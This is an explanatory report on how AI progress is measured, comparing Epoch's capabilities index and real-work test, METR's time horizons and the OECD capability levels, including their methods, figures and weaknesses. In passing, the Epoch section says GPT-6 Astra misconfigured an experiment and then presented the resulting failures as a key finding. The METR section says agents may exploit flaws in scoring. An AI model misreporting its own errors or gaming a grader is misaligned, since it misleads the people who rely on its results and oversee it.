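According to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index in October 2026, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The scores probably differ because Epoch refits the whole index when new results come in, which can change an unchanged model's score. By November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top.

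Scores have risen by around 15 points a year, though a few individual models are a weak basis for a trend. The two fixed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 20 points apart and came out 14 months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025. Over the next 14 months the best score rose by at least another 16 points. By Epoch's formula, a 15-point gain would take a model from 25% to about 88% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 68% on WeirdML.

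*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the scale to forecast AI capabilities and look for sudden accelerations. Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt" and notes that its test for accelerations assumes a single turning point, though progress might speed up gradually.

### Why an ECI score is not a human comparison

An ECI of 166 doesn't measure how close a model is to human performance. Epoch estimates the index entirely from AI results, so a benchmark's difficulty reflects only how hard it is for AI. The scale's reference values, 130 and 150, are arbitrary, much like the freezing point of water on the Fahrenheit scale.

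People would be hard to place on the scale even if they took the same tests as the models. The best models outscore human experts on GPQA Diamond, which would put an expert below them. But on ClockBench people score 90.1% and the best model scores 50.6%, which would put an ordinary person far above the models, so no single number would fit both results.

Epoch partly addresses this problem with separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The indices show where one model is stronger than another, but they still don't include human scores.

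### Epoch's test of real work

In a different test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. They marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

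Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because someone would have to find and fix the mistakes before Epoch could use the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done, because the criteria that AI meets may be the easier ones.

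In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the new leaders. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on the ECI. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

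The gap suggests that the index misses something that matters at work. Hong and colleagues point out that most benchmarks are limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. In their study, models did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that required judgement. But by Mantell and Stewart's count, the October study had only 11 tasks. If the November study was about as small, two or three tasks could account for much of the gap.

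The finding that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks were included. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI fails, much as the OECD's way of building its scales guaranteed middling ratings.

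Humanity's First Exam, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, shows that models score lower when they must be reliable, even on questions that are easy for people. It reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

### Shared data

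The AI Index and Epoch both show rapid progress since 2024, but they partly rely on the same numbers. Epoch is the source of the AI Index's results for GPQA Diamond, OSWorld and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Two of the eight comparisons in the table of human baselines above therefore use Epoch's data. Any error in Epoch's GPQA results would appear in both sources.

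Epoch's hub also includes METR's time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* takes the figures directly from METR's analysis, so a match between the two sites is not independent confirmation. The AI Index's technical chapter has no section on time horizons.

DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, and researchers from its AGI safety team helped write it, although Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product over which it has full rights. Epoch's work test is more independent of the other trackers because its staff set the tasks and graded the answers. However, the test covers only one research group's work and depends on that group's judgement of what counts as good enough.

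## Why does METR's time horizon rise so fast while the OECD levels look low?

METR measures the tasks AI agents can complete by how long they would take a human. By that measure, the best agents went from tasks of probably less than an hour in late 2024 to tasks of about a working week in late 2026. The OECD's only ratings put AI at level 2 or 3 out of 5 on every scale. Both results could be right, because METR's headline figure requires an agent to succeed only half the time, and its tasks come from fields in which AI is unusually strong.

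### Timing people, then testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's 2025 blog post of the same title explains that it measured task length because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps.

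METR starts by timing people on its tasks. According to its methods and results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

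Each agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR models the results with an S-shaped logistic curve, which can be written as:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives 50%. Epoch uses the same type of curve for its index, but estimates a test's difficulty from AI results, while METR uses human working time.

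METR uses the professionals' times only to set the length of each task. It doesn't compare their success rate with the agent's, and it leaves their failed attempts out of the average time. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI is half as good as a software engineer, since engineers sometimes fail these tasks too. It doesn't mean that an agent works for four hours either, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also warns that the professionals start each task without background knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

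### From half the time to reliably

METR's curve also gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$:

$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a $\beta$ of 1. For a success rate of 80%, the term in brackets is 0.25, so the horizon shrinks to one hour. For 99%, it is 1/99, and the horizon is about 2.4 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, so horizons can grow rapidly while reliable performance is still low.

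The curves of real agents can be flatter than this. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, at 12 hours, but its 80% horizon at just over one hour. Part of this gap comes from the choice of curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening everywhere. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the changed results were strictly better.

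The OECD requires reliable performance without specifying a success rate, but its standard is surely stricter than the 50% behind METR's 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6. If the OECD meant something like 80%, the relevant time horizon would be one or two hours. If it meant 99%, METR's data couldn't establish one.

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with ones it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An agent can therefore be dependable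 on some tasks far longer than its 80% horizon, but a user can't identify those tasks by length alone.

### Horizons from 2023 to May 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results, along with the estimate for Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR.

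| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
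| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The OECD's level 3 rating for language is based on GPT-4o. Better agents existed by November 2024, when the OECD finalised its ratings, but their horizons were probably shorter than the one hour that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached three months later. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered its estimated horizons for recent models by up to 20%. All the figures except the one for Opus 4.6 predate that correction.

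The confidence intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed humans on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

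METR's estimate of how fast the time horizon grows also depends on the tasks and the period. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, it doubled every 165 days on the old task suite and every 131 days on the new one. For models released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days on the new suite. Switching suites lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

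### How solid are the numbers?

METR found that its time horizon estimates depend most on the choice of tasks, which often changes them by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

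The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

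By contrast, averaging only successful human attempts can make a task look shorter than it is, because it leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time. In the pseudonymous reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

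Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which is that the logistic model assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they dropped this assumption, they found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time but climbs fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Dropping the assumption most changes the horizons of models METR had put between two and 15 minutes, which include GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

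Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that tasks longer than those in the current suite might bring another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, which METR's standard model would not detect.

### The update of November 2026

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines abilities of public models that could help speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

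The exponential trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from the technology publication The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold each year and would rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 38 hours within six months, so the two figures are consistent with the earlier record. In January 2026, Cotra had guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40.

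Results were much weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of AI benchmarks, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Hong saw the same pattern in a study of real tasks at Epoch, where no model met the employee standard. Developers can train a model repeatedly on coding tasks because a program can check whether the code runs, but they have no comparable check for whether a new research direction is worth pursuing.

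### Should a measure rate abilities or tasks?

The OECD considered organising its indicators around tasks, as labour economists often do. Economists moved from studying whole occupations to studying tasks because AI may affect one part of a job and not another. The OECD accepts that this was an advance for economics but argues that tasks are a poor way to describe AI. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of tasks, too many for a policy maker to follow. A single task also draws on several skills, and AI may be much better at some of them than at others.

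METR's suite of 228 tasks covers a small part of the economy. When an agent fails a ten-hour programming task, the result doesn't show whether the agent reasoned badly, forgot an earlier step or misunderstood the instructions. The OECD rates language, memory and problem solving separately to show which of them is weak.

In METR's favour, it measures its horizons with the same procedure for each new model. The scale is continuous, so it can register a few months of progress, while the OECD has issued one set of ratings in two years. Outsiders can also check METR's results using its public data, and two reanalyses, one by ErnestScribbler and one by Nguyen and Fithian, found specific faults. Nobody could reanalyse a panel's judgement that AI is at level 3 for creativity.

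A continuous scale can still be uneven, however. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes is an example. The OECD admits that its own levels are uneven too, so METR's advantage is finer measurement rather than equal steps.

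### How a long horizon can go with a low level

METR's tasks come from an area where AI has advanced especially fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The method hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried it on questions about videos, the time people needed had little correlation with whether AI succeeded. The OECD's scales also include social interaction and two kinds of robotics, and a programming horizon is almost no evidence of AI's ability in those areas.

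METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They have complete instructions and a definite measure of success, and the agent seldom has to deal with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests, which a program can pass even if a colleague would refuse to use it.

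Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap could be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' estimates for their own research work with METR-style horizons for the same models, both at 80% success. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimates and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam puts the METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours, and his ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. But he derived the METR-style horizons from ECI scores, so part of the gap may come from the conversion rather than from METR's measurements. METR's own results on messy tasks support the direction of the gap, but its size is doubtful.

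The contrast also comes partly from how the two scales are built. METR's time horizon doubles almost nine times between GPT-4o's five minutes and a 40-hour week, while an OECD rating that starts at level 2 can rise only three levels. The OECD rating rises only when AI gains a new kind of ability. For example, level 4 in language requires a system that keeps learning during use. An agent could go from one-hour to week-long programming tasks without that ability, and its language rating would rightly stay at 3.

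These differences would remain even if the OECD updated its ratings, but the age of the ratings makes the contrast look larger than it is. A rating from November 2024 should be compared with a time horizon from the same time, which was probably between five minutes and an hour. In March 2025, METR wrote that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant, which fits OECD ratings of 2 and 3 quite well. Most of the growth that now makes the OECD levels look low came afterwards. New ratings might well be higher for problem solving, but METR's results give no reason to expect a change on the two robotics scales.
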